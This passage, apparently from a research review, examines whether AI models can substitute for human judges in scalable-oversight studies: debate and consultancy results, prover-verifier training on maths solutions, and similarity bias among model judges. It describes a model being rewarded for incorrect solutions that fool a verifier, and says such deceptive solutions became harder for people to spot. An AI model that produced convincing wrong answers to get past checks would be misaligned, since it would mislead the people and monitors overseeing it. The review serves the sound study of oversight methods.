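| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The paper's title is stronger than these figures justify. People's initial accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even switching answers at random would have raised it. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate experiment, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing.

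The two models in the table were weaker than the debaters but knew far more about the topics than the participants did, so they could gain 15 points at most, and GPT-5.2's improvement removed more than a third of its mistakes. But prior knowledge doesn't fully explain why debate helped the models less than it helped people. Carro and colleagues also tested smaller models and prompted judges to start from a false belief, and in most settings debate still helped the models less.

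People and models differed more clearly when their judgments were combined. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, while no method of combining judges significantly improved the models' accuracy, even with more judges. A likely reason, given by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, is that asking the same model repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. Someone who tested panels only with models might give up on a method that works for people.

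The results for consultancy are harder to explain, because it helped people in Khan and colleagues' experiment but not in the two later ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who were unsure beforehand were equally persuaded by true and false claims when they talked with a single model. Khan and colleagues' judges had a tool that identified genuine quotations, which may have helped them tell true claims from false ones.

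The difference in capability between judge and debater can matter too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which supervisors succeeded less often as the system they supervised became stronger. Carro and colleagues consider the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and their judges to be largest when the judges are people or small open models, and smallest when they are models such as GPT-5.2. A small model might therefore be closer than a strong one to a person's level of disadvantage, but Kenton and colleagues' results with Gemma 7B show that it may be too weak to follow the arguments at all.

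### Solutions that small models can check

The best evidence that a small model can stand in for people comes from research on making solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them.

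Kirchner and colleagues then added a small model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the other for incorrect solutions that did. After each round, they trained a new verifier on these solutions as well, which made it harder to fool.

To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave 75 human raters 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four raters who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments. Raters became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions from the helpful role as the training progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the large model had written before the training, and more of them were correct. They were still correct less often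 than solutions from a model trained only for correctness, so the improvement in clarity meant giving up some accuracy.

The verifier in the main experiment was useful with a thousandth of the large model's training compute. With one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. With a verifier as large as the solver, the solutions were usually correct but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small model can't check the work and that a large solver can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

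In another version of the training, the large model had no assigned roles and was rewarded only for convincing the small verifier. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. This comparison comes from a pilot in which ten raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. The same pilot produced the finding that incorrect solutions became harder for people to spot as they became more convincing to verifiers.

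The main experiment is good evidence that the training method also works with people, at least for school mathematics. It is weaker evidence about non-expert judgment, because the raters' main disadvantage was lack of time. Someone who misses an arithmetic mistake in 45 seconds might find it in five minutes, but extra time won't help someone catch a medical error if they don't know that ibuprofen raises blood pressure.

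### Agreement on individual verdicts

Researchers can find the right method using a model as the judge even if the model disagrees with people about many individual answers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, and GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time. Two judges with those accuracies could agree on anywhere from 40 percent of true-or-false claims to nearly all of them, depending on how much their errors overlapped.

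Larger models tend to be better proxies when the goal is to match people's opinions. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares models' scores for debate speeches with human scores. Larger models generally agreed more with the average human score, and some, including a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another. However, strong models tended to give lower scores than people did.

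Similarity between the judge and the model it supervises creates a different problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models using a version of error consistency that also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

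A capable model judge may accept a false argument because it shares the debater's mistaken belief, where a person might object. Experiments with such judges would then underestimate how well human oversight works. They would overestimate it when a debater exploits a misconception that people hold and the judge does not. These errors could offset each other, so a study with both could still report a realistic average accuracy.

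Smaller judges are also biased towards models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing the official answers. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions right (51 percent compared with 41). After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for the larger ones.
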